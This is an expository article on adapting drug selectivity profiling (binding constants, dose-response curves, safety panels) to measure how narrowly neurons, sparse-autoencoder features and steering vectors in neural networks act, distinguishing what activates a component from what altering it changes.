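# Measuring how narrowly a neural network component acts, using methods from drug selectivity profiling

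## What selectivity means for a drug and for a network component

Selectivity is the extent to which something acts on one target and leaves others alone. Pharmacologists call a drug selective if it blocks one protein and few others, and promiscuous if it blocks dozens. Poor selectivity can underlie toxicity and side effects, as Uitdehaag and Zaman (2011) point out in *A theoretical entropy score as a single value to express inhibitor selectivity*. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, make comparable claims about parts of a network, such as that one neuron represents the colour blue or that one vector makes a chatbot's answers shorter. Drug developers check their claims by testing each compound against a panel, which is a fixed set of proteins. Interpretability has no agreed equivalent, though several researchers have begun to build one, some with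 pharmacology in mind.

### Neurons, features and steering vectors

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer of the network reads and adds to. A neuron is one unit inside a layer, and its activation at each token is a single number. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the simple case of a neuron whose activation is large whenever the token is "blue" and near zero otherwise. Raising or lowering that activation shifts the output towards or away from blue things. Some real neurons have effects almost as simple. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) reports one in the model Qwen3-4B that switches English output to Chinese, and another in Llama-3.1-8B that makes the model multiply when prompted to add.

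Many neurons are harder to name because they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Interpretability researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and neuroscientists call the same phenomenon in brains mixed selectivity. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, so any additional directions must overlap with others. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) observes that some directions must then be polysemantic. This overlap affects selectivity because a push along one direction is also a small push along its neighbours.

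Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to undo some of this. An SAE is a second network that rewrites an activation *h* as a sum of a few active parts,

*h* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …,

where *b* is a constant, the *d*s are learned directions, and only a handful of the *z*s differ from zero for any one input. Each direction is an SAE feature. The hope is that features will be monosemantic, meaning that each stands for one concept only. There are often tens of thousands of them, so a language model usually writes the labels after reading text on which the feature was active. The public catalogue Neuronpedia, for instance, lists a feature of the small model GPT-2 under the machine-written label "words related to the concept of selectivity".

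A steering vector starts from a behaviour and works back to a direction. In the standard recipe, which *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) sets out, a researcher collects *N* pairs of responses to the same prompts, one response in each pair showing the behaviour and the other not, and averages the difference in activations:

*v* = (1/*N*) Σ (*a*⁺ − *a*⁻).

Adding the result back during generation, *h*′ = *h* + α*v*, steers the model towards the behaviour when the steering strength α is positive and away from it when α is negative. For example, the forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* subtracts the activations at the word "hawk" from those at the word "owl" in an otherwise identical sentence, then adds the difference while asking Google's Gemma 3 models what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon). The smaller models could be made to answer "owl", but the larger ones became incoherent before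 they did.

Neurons, SAE features and steering vectors are all components of a model in the loose sense that a person can pick out and alter each one.

### Two claims in one label

Saying that a feature "is for" concision makes two claims, that altering the feature changes how concise the model is and that it changes little else. Nobody would call something a concision feature if it also made answers ruder and changed their language. The two claims need different tests. Goyal and Daumé (2026) note in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that researchers have widely studied whether steering works, but that evaluations of whether it alters only the intended property remain limited.

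The second claim often fails. Making a model more concise can also make it seem less expert, an example that Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) cite in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. Steering with SAE features produced more off-target than on-target changes overall in a model that writes radiology reports, according to *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025).

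The usual evidence for a label is a list of top-activating examples, the passages of text that activated the component most. Such a list tests neither claim, because nobody has altered anything. It can also mislead about which inputs activate the component. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labeled as responding to web development instructions. Text generated to fit that label did not activate the feature, which instead responded to code in the programming language Dart. Another feature, labeled as responding to third-person singular verbs, responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) classes selected activating examples alone as weak evidence even for a description of the feature.

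Even when a label correctly describes a feature's inputs, the feature may not have the corresponding effect on the model's output. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how often the effect follows in two small language models. For each SAE feature, the experimenters found the next token most over-represented among its activations and treated that token as the feature's concept. They kept the 150 features with the strongest association in each of four set-ups, removed each feature's contribution from the model on fresh text, and checked whether predictions of the concept worsened by more than predictions elsewhere. That happened for 45 per cent of the features they could evaluate, against 0.5 per cent of control features with matched activity. A strong association is therefore informative, but more than half of the evaluated features lacked support for a specific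 effect. The true share with a specific effect may be higher, because other features can carry the same information and hide the effect of removing one.

We need two separate terms for a network component's selectivity. Response selectivity is how few kinds of input activate the component. Effect selectivity is how few behaviours change when someone alters it. The kind of drug selectivity that matters to a patient is closer to effect selectivity.

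### How a drug's selectivity depends on its dose

A drug's target is the protein its makers want it to act on, and every other protein it acts on is an off-target. Much of the work on measuring selectivity has been done on kinases, a family of over 500 similar human proteins. Because kinases resemble one another, a molecule that fits one tends to fit others.

The dissociation constant, Kd, expresses how tightly a drug binds a given protein. It is the concentration at which the drug occupies half of the copies of that protein, so a lower Kd means tighter binding. For simple binding, the occupied fraction at a free drug concentration *C* is

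occupancy = *C* / (*C* + Kd).

Uitdehaag and Zaman consider a compound that binds one kinase with a Kd of 1 nanomolar (nM) and another with a Kd of 1 micromolar (1,000 nM). For these values, the formula gives the following occupancies.

| Drug concentration | Kinase X (Kd 1 nM) | Kinase Y (Kd 1,000 nM) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nM | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 nM | 91% | 1% |
| 1,000 nM | 99.9% | 50% |
| 10,000 nM | 99.99% | 91% |

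At 10 nM the compound inhibits X selectively. At 10,000 nM it blocks both kinases almost completely, so a test at that concentration alone would make it look unselective. A second compound with a Kd of 1 nM for both kinases would inhibit them equally at every concentration. Real drugs also differ widely in selectivity. In a data set of 38 inhibitors and 290 kinases that Uitdehaag and Zaman reanalysed, staurosporine bound 87 per cent of the kinases with a Kd below 3 micromolar, while GW-2580 bound about 1 per cent.

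Binding is the first step in a drug's effect. A dose-response curve plots that effect against the dose, and pharmacologists read two quantities from it. Potency is measured by the EC50, the dose that gives half of the drug's maximal effect. Efficacy is the largest effect the drug can produce. A drug can be potent but have low efficacy if a small dose produces its maximal effect and that effect is weak.

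### What corresponds to what

The drug vocabulary carries over to networks fairly naturally. The table pairs the terms and illustrates each with a steering vector for concise answers.

| Pharmacology | Neural network | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compound | Component | The vector for concision |
| Target | The behaviour in the component's label | How concise the answers are |
| Off-target | Any other behaviour | How expert the answers sound |
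| Panel of proteins | Fixed list of behaviours | The 67 behaviours that Ong and colleagues score |
| Concentration | Steering strength | The coefficient α |
| Potency (EC50) | Strength that gives half of the maximal effect | The α at which half of the possible shortening has occurred |
| Efficacy | Largest effect the component can produce | The greatest shortening at any strength |
| Toxicity | Loss of coherence | Repeated phrases, answers of two or three words |
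| A compound's profile across the panel | One row of the cross-effect matrix | The change in every listed behaviour when the vector for concision is active |

The cross-effect matrix in the last row of the table comes from Ong and colleagues. Each row is a behaviour they steered, each column is a behaviour they measured, and each cell shows how much steering the first changed the second.

The toxicity row has the most evidence behind it. Liu compares a single-neuron intervention to a compound that has no effect at a low dose, controls the behaviour within a therapeutic window, and makes the output collapse at an overdose. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, saw this pattern with a vector meant to make an AI agent act more independently. At strength 2, the agent's use of tools such as web search rose from 0.30 to 2.10 calls per scenario;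 at strength 5, it made no tool calls. The coherence limit is the strength above which output degenerates, and researchers set it by convention. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), which calls its steering strengths doses, requires among other things that at least 75 per cent of the model's turns pass an automatic coherence check. Even here the analogy is imperfect, because a doctor can still measure the blood pressure of a patient with liver damage, but a model that repeats one phrase has no meaningful score for politeness or expertise.

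One commenter on *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* objected to the comparison, arguing that drugs act on general settings of the brain, much as a change of sampling temperature acts on a model, and that no drug makes a person talk about rabbits in every conversation. Another replied that the parallel between dosage and steering strength still holds. The second commenter has the better case for measuring selectivity, because a selectivity panel requires only an agent, a dose and a list of things the agent might affect. The objection concerns what psychoactive drugs do to thought, which is a separate question.

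### Where the correspondence breaks

The most basic difference is physical. Drug molecules spread over the available proteins according to a Boltzmann distribution, in which the binding energy (set by the logarithm of Kd) determines each protein's share. If a little of the two-kinase compound goes into a mixture with equal amounts of X and Y, about 99.9 per cent of the bound drug ends up on X, where it is unavailable to Y. Steering has no such equilibrium, since later layers all receive the same altered activations and a large effect on concision doesn't use up anything needed for an effect on expertise.

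Steering effects level off at high strength, as binding curves do, but for a different reason. The network normalises its activations before each layer uses them, which discards their length and keeps their direction. Adding more of a vector therefore rotates the activation towards that vector, and has no further effect once the two align. Liu writes the alignment as *g*/√(1 + *g*²), where *g* is the size of the added vector relative to the original activation, and found that six model architectures followed this curve to two decimal places. The curve is the same for every behaviour, so its shape provides no information comparable to a Kd. The behaviour changes when the rotation passes some threshold, which Liu has to measure separately.

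An EC50 for steering therefore describes a curve in one setting and is not a physical constant. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found that it can shift when the same model moves from chat to work as a tool-using agent. The curve also need not rise steadily the way a protein's occupancy does. One of Yap's vectors was meant to make an agent more likely to use tools. The agent made no tool call in 38 per cent of scenarios without steering, 58 per cent at strength 2 and 26 per cent at strength 3.

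Unlike a drug's concentration or occupancy, steering strength can be negative, and so can the effect of steering at a positive strength. Ong and colleagues found that steering one of their models towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, while steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Some drugs activate a protein and others block it, but the common selectivity measures take binding or inhibition as their input and don't distinguish positive from negative effects. Anyone who applies these measures to steering has to decide whether an increase and a decrease of equal size count as the same amount of side effect.

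Kinases are separate proteins however anyone groups them, but the behaviours on a panel are separate items because a tester listed them that way. Yap scored an agent as autonomous if it never asked the user for help and as deferential if it asked at least once, so every vector that raised one score had to lower the other by the same amount. This looks like an off-target effect but follows from the definitions. The length of the list also matters. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) scores a neuron's selectivity for a concept as that concept's share of a total over all listed concepts, and warns that shorter lists tend to give higher scores. A neuron with values of 4, 2 and 2 for three concepts scores 0.50 on the first. Removing the third concept from the list raises that score to 0.67, though the network hasn't changed. Pharmacologists also choose their panels, and a small panel can make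 a drug look more selective than it is.

Researchers can alter a component in several ways. Adding puts a fixed amount of its direction into the activations, clamping holds the component at a chosen value, and ablating removes its contribution. These operations can change the component in opposite directions. If a researcher clamps a feature at 5, its value rises by 5 in a passage where it was 0 and falls by 3 in a passage where it was 8. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, used addition to avoid this reversal.

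Ablation and addition also test different things. If removing a feature destroys a behaviour, the model needed that feature under the conditions of the test. If adding it produces the behaviour, the direction can be sufficient in that context, though the addition may bypass the computation that would normally create the feature, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. In a preliminary check in *Many Are My Names* (2026), ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour it was known to be tied to, because other features carried the same behaviour, whereas steering along the feature's direction made the behaviour appear clearly. A component's selectivity figure therefore depends on the operation used to measure it, so a report needs to state the operation, just as a drug result needs to state the dose.

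### How far the borrowing has gone

Some steering papers from 2026 borrow openly from pharmacology. Pinto estimates EC50 values and separates potency from efficacy, and Liu invokes the dose-response relationship "in the pharmacological sense". Others have built something close to a drug panel without presenting it as one. For example, Ong and colleagues cover 67 behaviours, and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) uses eleven measures of side effects.

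No published work appears to have applied an established drug selectivity index to neurons, SAE features or steering vectors. The closest substitutes are ratios that interpretability researchers devised themselves. Yap divides a steering vector's effect on its intended trait by its largest effect on any other trait, and none of the five vectors tested scored above 1. *ECG-InterpBench* (2026), which tests networks that read heart recordings, uses a "wrong-behavior index" that instead divides the off-target change by the effect on the target.

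## Deciding whether to measure what activates a component or what it changes

Anyone testing a component has to decide whether to measure its response selectivity, its effect selectivity or both. Pharmacologists face a similar choice. A binding assay measures how tightly a compound binds to a purified protein, while a cell assay measures what the compound does in a living cell. Binding is evidence about a drug's effect, but a compound that binds tightly may still do nothing in a cell because it can't cross the membrane, or because another protein takes over the blocked one's job.

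In a network, the two kinds of selectivity can differ because different weights determine them. An SAE's encoder weights set how active each feature is on a given input, while its decoder holds the direction that each feature adds to the activations. Training couples the two only loosely. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a decoder direction can match a concept even if the encoder never activates the feature when that concept is present. A neuron likewise has separate incoming and outgoing weights, and its effect also depends on the layers after it.

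### Three ways to measure response

Measuring what activates a component requires no intervention on the model. A researcher runs the model on many inputs, records the component's activation on each, and summarises how unevenly the activation is spread across them.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, took an index from neuroscience and applied it to networks that sort images into classes. For each unit (a neuron, or a group of neurons that apply one filter across the image) they averaged the activation over each class and computed

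class selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the mean for the class that activates the unit most and μ_rest is the mean over all other classes. The index is 0 when every class activates the unit equally and 1 when only one class activates it at all.

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, used entropy instead. They fed a model text in several languages and recorded *p*ₖ, the share of tokens in language *k* on which a neuron's activation exceeded zero. Dividing each *p*ₖ by the sum over all languages gives shares *p*′ₖ that add up to 1, and

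entropy = −Σ *p*′ₖ log *p*′ₖ.

Low entropy means one or two languages account for most of the neuron's activity. (Uitdehaag and Zaman's selectivity entropy for drugs has the same form.) Tang and colleagues kept the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy. They also required each neuron to be active on a minimum share of tokens in at least one language. This minimum was 51.5 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

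This example uses three invented neurons and four languages. The percentages are the shares of tokens on which each neuron is active. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume an active neuron always has the value 1, so the percentages are also mean activations.

| Neuron | French | Spanish | Chinese | Vietnamese | Class selectivity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.75 | 0.94 |
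| B | 60% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| C | 7% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.75 | 0.94 |

Class selectivity ranks A as more selective than B, but entropy ranks B as more selective because only two languages ever activate it. Both rankings are valid, since class selectivity penalises a strong response to a second language, while entropy penalises activity scattered over many languages. Both formulas depend only on ratios, so C, which is almost always inactive, gets the same scores as A.

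The minimum activity requirement removes C but keeps B, which then counts as specific to both French and Spanish. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) raises this as a weakness of the method, and *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) adds that the results depend heavily on the thresholds. The entropy measure is still used, for instance in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), so it helps to check which thresholds produced a count of "language-specific neurons".

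Both formulas require someone to list the categories beforehand. Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, avoid this for models that process images. Their monosemanticity score asks whether the images that activate a component resemble one another:

score = Σ *a*ₙ*a*ₘ*s*ₙₘ / Σ *a*ₙ*a*ₘ,

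summed over all pairs of different images. Here *a*ₙ is the component's activation on image *n*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *s*ₙₘ is the similarity of images *n* and *m* according to a separate image model. Suppose two photographs of parrots activate a feature at 1, a photograph of a ruler activates it at 0.5, and nothing else activates it. If the parrots have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler, the score is 0.5. If the ruler's activation drops to 0.1, the score rises to 0.77.

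To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people two sets of images and asked which was more focused on a single concept. They collected three answers to each of 1,000 such questions from 71 people, and the majority answer agreed with the score 82.8 per cent of the time. Agreement was 100 per cent when the two scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 56.6 per cent, barely better than guessing, when they differed by less than 0.1. A small difference between two features' scores therefore means little. A high score can also rest on little evidence, because a feature that only two images activate gets the similarity of those two images as its score.

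The score also depends on the image model used to measure similarity. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes an alternative score that needs no outside model and largely agrees with scores that use one.

### One unit, several verdicts

Disagreement was built into the invented neurons, but it also occurs in real units. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several selectivity measures on AlexNet, an early image classifier, in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They used 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly. One unit looked like a detector of Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 showed Monarchs, a precision of 0.98. Earlier researchers had called any unit with a precision above 0.75 an object detector. The unit's class selectivity was 0.92.

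But those 59 photographs were only 5 per cent of the 1,241 Monarchs in the collection, and 72 Monarchs didn't activate the unit at all. A lower threshold catches more Monarchs but also lets in photographs of other things. To balance the two, Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest sum of recall (the share of Monarchs above it) and specificity (the share of other photographs below it). More than 99 per cent of the photographs above that threshold showed something other than a Monarch. Much of this is because Monarchs were rare. Only about one photograph in 580 showed one, so a unit can exclude most other photographs and still let through far more of them than Monarchs. The figure is still informative because a monitor for rare events has the same difficulty.

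Many other units showed the same disagreement. In a later layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested had a class selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. No unit in any of the three layers perfectly separated one class from all the others. The preferred class could also depend on the method used to identify it. Gale and colleagues generated images to activate particular units as strongly as possible, then asked people what the images showed. In one layer, people consistently recognised an object for only about 3 per cent of the units. For those units, their answer matched the class with the highest mean activation only 19 per cent of the time.

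How narrowly a component seems to respond depends largely on how far below its strongest activations a measure reaches. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) examined a shortcut that combines three quantities SAE developers already track during training: reconstruction error, sparsity and the share of features that never activate. The combination had a rank correlation of 0.71 with monosemanticity among the strongest activations, but only 0.36 over the full range. Someone who inspects only the top examples will usually overestimate how monosemantic a feature is.

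Top examples also don't show which inputs a feature misses. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests for misses by generating new text similar to a feature's activating examples and checking whether the feature activates. Eight features had an automated interpretability score above 0.9 but activated on none of the new text. The test may have caused three of these failures, because the generated passages opened with the words meant to activate the feature. Automated scores can also be too low. Some features responded reliably to new text but had low scores, and most of those looked interpretable to a human reader.

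### When the meaning changes with the data

All response measures depend on the choice of inputs, and Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how badly that choice can mislead. They looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. The sentences from any one of three datasets would have supported a confident label, but the labels would have differed. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and opened with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking documents and business cards out of pockets and briefcases.

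To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues used four collections totalling 624,712 sentences. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they had been chosen using a neuron, a random direction in activation space or chance. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, 82 per cent of those for random directions and 14 per cent of those drawn by chance. The average neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

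This happens partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection occupies its own region of the space. For any direction, the sentences furthest along it within one collection tend to be neighbours, so they share a topic. The furthest sentences in another collection lie in a different region and share a different topic. A consistent list of top examples may therefore result more from how the sentences are arranged than from the neuron.

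Some directions kept their meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked, for each pairing of a neuron with a word, whether the word became steadily more frequent or steadily less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. This held for 23 to 30 per cent of pairings within a single dataset and for 1.9 per cent across all four datasets. The experiment used one old model and whole-sentence representations, and SAE features may well do better. Even so, it suggests that any label based on activations should rest on a pattern that holds when the dataset changes and is stronger than the pattern for a random direction.

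Whether a feature counts as monosemantic can also depend on how finely the concepts are divided. A feature that responds to every bird is monosemantic if the concept is "bird" and polysemantic if the concepts are "parrot" and "owl". *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) states that every judgement of monosemanticity depends on this choice, the input data and the evaluation procedure, and therefore does not treat the term as a fixed formal definition.

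### Whether response predicts effect

Suppose a component passes every one of these checks. It may still do little when someone alters it. Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095. In a network trained on small photographs it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so the more selective units there mattered less. (Whether selectivity helps a network to learn is a separate question, which *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) takes up.)

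Morcos and colleagues measured the total rise in error, which shows how important a unit is but not how narrowly it acts. A unit could matter little overall and still affect only one class. Their result is often read more broadly than this measurement supports. Gale and colleagues cite a later experiment in which removing the most selective units tended to hurt performance on the matching class more than on the others.

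Tang and colleagues measured effects across languages by switching off the neurons specific to each language in LLaMA-2 and having GPT-4 grade the model's answers from 1 to 10. Switching off the Spanish neurons lowered the Spanish grade from 3.51 to 2.01 and the French grade from 4.19 to 2.57, a slightly larger drop. The grades for Chinese, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese each fell by less than one point, and switching off random neurons changed the French and Spanish grades by less than 0.2. How narrowly the neurons responded therefore partly predicted how narrow their effects were, but not for French, the most closely related of these languages to Spanish. Some of the effect on French is to be expected, because the method lets one neuron count as specific to two languages.

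For SAE features, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored response and effect separately. Their method starts from the logit lens, a technique that converts a feature's direction straight into a list of the tokens it would promote if no further layers intervened. They took the top 20 tokens on the list. A feature's input score is the share of its top-activating tokens that appear on that list. For the output score, they amplified the feature while the model read the neutral prompt "In my experience," and found the listed token that the model then ranked highest. With *p* as that token's probability, *r* as its rank and |V| as the size of the vocabulary, they calculated

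*P* = (1 − *r*/|V|) · *p*,

and the output score is the value of *P* with the feature amplified minus its value without.

One feature in layer 8 of Google's Gemma 2 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was nearly zero. Steering with it had no clear effect at low and medium strengths, but at high strength the model repeated "school", as though continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair. Few of the 6,800 sampled features scored high on both. High input scores clustered in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third.

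Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with low output scores improved steering two- to threefold on AxBench, a public benchmark in which a language model grades steered text. That figure compares their filtered result with the scores AxBench had published. In their own runs, adding the filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another, so the filter itself is useful but contributes less than the reported gain. More recently, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several tasks and steering methods that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour aren't the best ones for steering.

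In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether more interpretable SAEs also steer better, comparing whole SAEs. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they had a judge model describe each sampled feature from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. To measure steering, they had a judge model grade whether the steered text contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Across all pairs of SAEs, the rank correlation between the two measures (Kendall's τ) was 0.298, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Excluding ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

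The relationship was strongest (0.54) among the sparsest SAEs, which have about 50 active features per token. Among those with 160 or more, no correlation was distinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues also found that steering scores rose considerably when they selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Interpretability did not predict which SAEs would gain most (τ = −0.069, with an interval that includes zero). They take this as a sign that the gap between interpretability and steering widens among the most effective features. The evidence for that is weaker, because they expressed each gain as a percentage of the SAE's original score, which makes large gains easier for SAEs that started with low scores.

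Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, ask whether one direction can work well both for detecting a concept and for changing the model's output. They chose concepts in advance, such as the gender of a pronoun or the language of a text, and built directions for them in six ways across 15 tasks and ten language models. The detection score is the lowest of several measures of how well a direction separates its concept from neutral text and from rival concepts, so one serious confusion is enough to make it low. The intervention score is the average change in the probability of the target word when they pushed the model towards the concept and away from it. They allowed only pushes that lowered the model's general language-modelling score by at most 1 per cent.

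The standard steering vector, an average difference in activations, was the best detector. The best directions for intervention came from gradients, which describe how the model's error changes when its activations or weights shift slightly. A direction built from activation gradients had roughly twice the effect of the standard vector, although both were added to the same activations. SAE features had the smallest average effect.

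Two features of the design may exaggerate the split. First, Drechsel and Herbold chose the layer for each steering vector by its detection score, which could weaken the vector as an intervention. When they used all layers at once, directions based on weight gradients remained the strongest for intervention, but the advantage of activation gradients largely disappeared. Second, "she" or "he" can be detected from activations only once the word is in the text, whereas an intervention has to act at an earlier position, before the model writes the word. Choosing SAE features from the earlier position raised their average effect from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below the gradient methods, so position is at most part of the explanation.

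A feature can also have a strong effect that its label doesn't describe. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied features whose top-activating examples were disclaimers in which a model describes itself as an AI. Steering with them made a Qwen model adopt a contemplative voice and a Gemma model speak as a collective "we". *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reviews earlier work reporting that effects can also differ between prompts and sometimes run opposite to the intended direction.

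Most of these experiments measure whether a component has its intended effect, and only partly whether it has others. For example, Arad and colleagues' output score would be just as high for a feature that promoted "hair" and also made the model rude as for one that only promoted "hair". The experiments show that a component's response is a poor guide to its on-target effect. It would be surprising if response predicted off-target effects well, but only a panel can test for them.

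### Choosing by use

The choice depends on what someone intends to do with the component.

A monitor reads a component's activation and raises an alarm above some threshold, so the relevant measurement is what activates the component. Its effects don't matter, because nobody alters it. The "primary" feature would be a reasonable monitor for the word "primary" even though it is useless for steering. The figures to report are the share of true cases the monitor catches and the share of its alarms that are false, measured on more than one dataset, with the threshold and the rarity of true cases expected in use. A class selectivity index or an entropy can't replace these figures, as the butterfly unit shows.

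Components for an intervention should be chosen by measuring what they change. A tidy list of activating examples is neither necessary nor sufficient for a component to be a good target, and shortlisting candidates by their activations risks discarding the best ones. Arad and colleagues' output score is a better first filter and takes a single pass through the model per feature. Features that pass this filter then need testing against a panel of behaviours.

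A claim that a component is monosemantic needs evidence of both what activates it and what it changes, because people who read "the concision feature" will assume that it detects and controls concision. Having both kinds of evidence also helps when the aim is only to describe a feature. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a language model predicted which images would activate a visual feature more strongly, using examples of images with high and low activation. Adding pictures of what changed when the experimenters altered the feature improved the model's accuracy in seven of eight settings.

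Steering vectors can go through both tests too. A vector has no activation of its own, but its cosine with the model's activations can serve as one, as it does for Drechsel and Herbold. If a component passes only one test, its label should cover only what that test showed, such as "responds to requests for short answers" or "shortens answers".

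## Choosing the panel of behaviours to test

The same component can look narrow or broad depending on which behaviours are tested. Drug developers, who have faced this problem for longer, use two kinds of panel for different purposes.

### Relatives of the target and known hazards

A family-wide panel covers the close relatives of a drug's target. For a kinase inhibitor, this means testing it against as many of the 500 or so human kinases as a laboratory can produce. *The Missing Enzymes* (Maciag and Karamyan, 2025) found that studies of kinase inhibitors tested them against more than 220 kinases on average.

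A safety panel covers proteins that may not resemble the target but cause harm when a drug hits them. The best-known example is hERG, a potassium channel that helps the heart reset electrically after each beat. Blocking it delays the reset and can trigger a fatal arrhythmia. Drugs with very different structures and purposes block hERG. *Facilitation of hERG Activation by Its Blocker* lists two antihistamines, an antipsychotic and an antibacterial among those that left the market as a result.

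In 2012 Bowes and colleagues, working across AstraZeneca, GlaxoSmithKline, Novartis and Pfizer, proposed a safety panel of 44 proteins: 24 membrane receptors, eight ion channels, six enzymes, three transporters, two nuclear receptors and one kinase. Laboratories usually start by testing a drug at one concentration, 10 micromolar, and count a hit when binding exceeds 50 per cent. *Are Non-animal Systemic Safety Assessments Protective?* follows this convention. Laboratories then measure the hits more closely. For example, *Optimization of Selective and CNS Penetrant Alkyne-Based TREK Inhibitors* reports a compound that hit two of 68 proteins. One was the adenosine A3 receptor, where the compound reached half its maximal effect at 0.38 micromolar in a binding test but needed 5.37 micromolar, 14 times as much, in a test of function.

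Regulators let companies choose most of the proteins they test a drug against. Maciag and Karamyan report that hERG is the only one that both American and European regulators require for every new drug. In the 85 studies they examined, panels ranged from 30 to more than 250 proteins. One contractor, Eurofins, ran nearly 70 per cent of the screens and sells a standard panel identical to the 2012 list.

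This convention has left gaps. Enzymes other than kinases are the largest class of targets for approved drugs, yet they made up only 11 per cent of the proteins on these panels, and 22 per cent of the studies tested none. Brennan and colleagues surveyed 18 companies for a 2024 review and recommended a panel with 20 kinases instead of one, but other enzymes still made up only 12 per cent of it. The 2012 list also leans towards the heart and circulation. *Challenging the status quo* counts 30 of the list's 44 proteins as relevant to them.

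A protein's inclusion on a safety panel doesn't guarantee that it predicts harm. In *A preclinical secondary pharmacology resource illuminates target-adverse drug reaction associations*, Sutherland, Yonchev and colleagues (2023) tested 1,958 drugs in 200 assays and compared the results with each drug's recorded side effects. Three major reviews had linked 60 proteins to particular side effects. Of the 719 links with enough data to test, 64 per cent were not statistically significant. Some of these links may still be real, because few of the drugs hit certain proteins, so tests involving those proteins had little statistical power.

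In *Safetyome and specialized panels for over 3,000 phenotypes*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to choose proteins by systematic search rather than habit. They combined nine databases of human genetics and pharmacology, scored each protein by the evidence linking it to a disorder, and found 11,713 candidates. From these they selected a core panel of 500 and over 3,000 smaller panels for investigating particular symptoms. Companies typically test 70 to 200 proteins. Nobody has done comparable work to establish which changes in a language model's behaviour predict harm to its users.

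### What a family-wide panel found

Mills, Hug and colleagues tested 192 compounds on a family-wide panel of 468 targets in *Polypharmacology is an enduring and nearly universal property of kinase inhibitors* (2026). The compounds included 44 approved drugs, 98 that had entered clinical trials and 50 laboratory tools. The targets were all kinases: 406 normal human ones, 59 mutant forms and three from disease-causing microbes. For each pairing, they mixed the compound and the kinase with a fixed molecule that also binds the kinase, then measured how much kinase still stuck to that molecule. When a compound binds the kinase tightly, almost no kinase sticks to the fixed molecule.

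The researchers measured binding at 12.5 nanomolar, 100 nanomolar, 1 micromolar and 10 micromolar, which gave 89,856 dose-response curves. They discarded the curves in which binding did not rise with concentration, about 1 per cent of the total, and estimated a Kd for each pairing. The estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with existing biochemical measurements in the public database ChEMBL.

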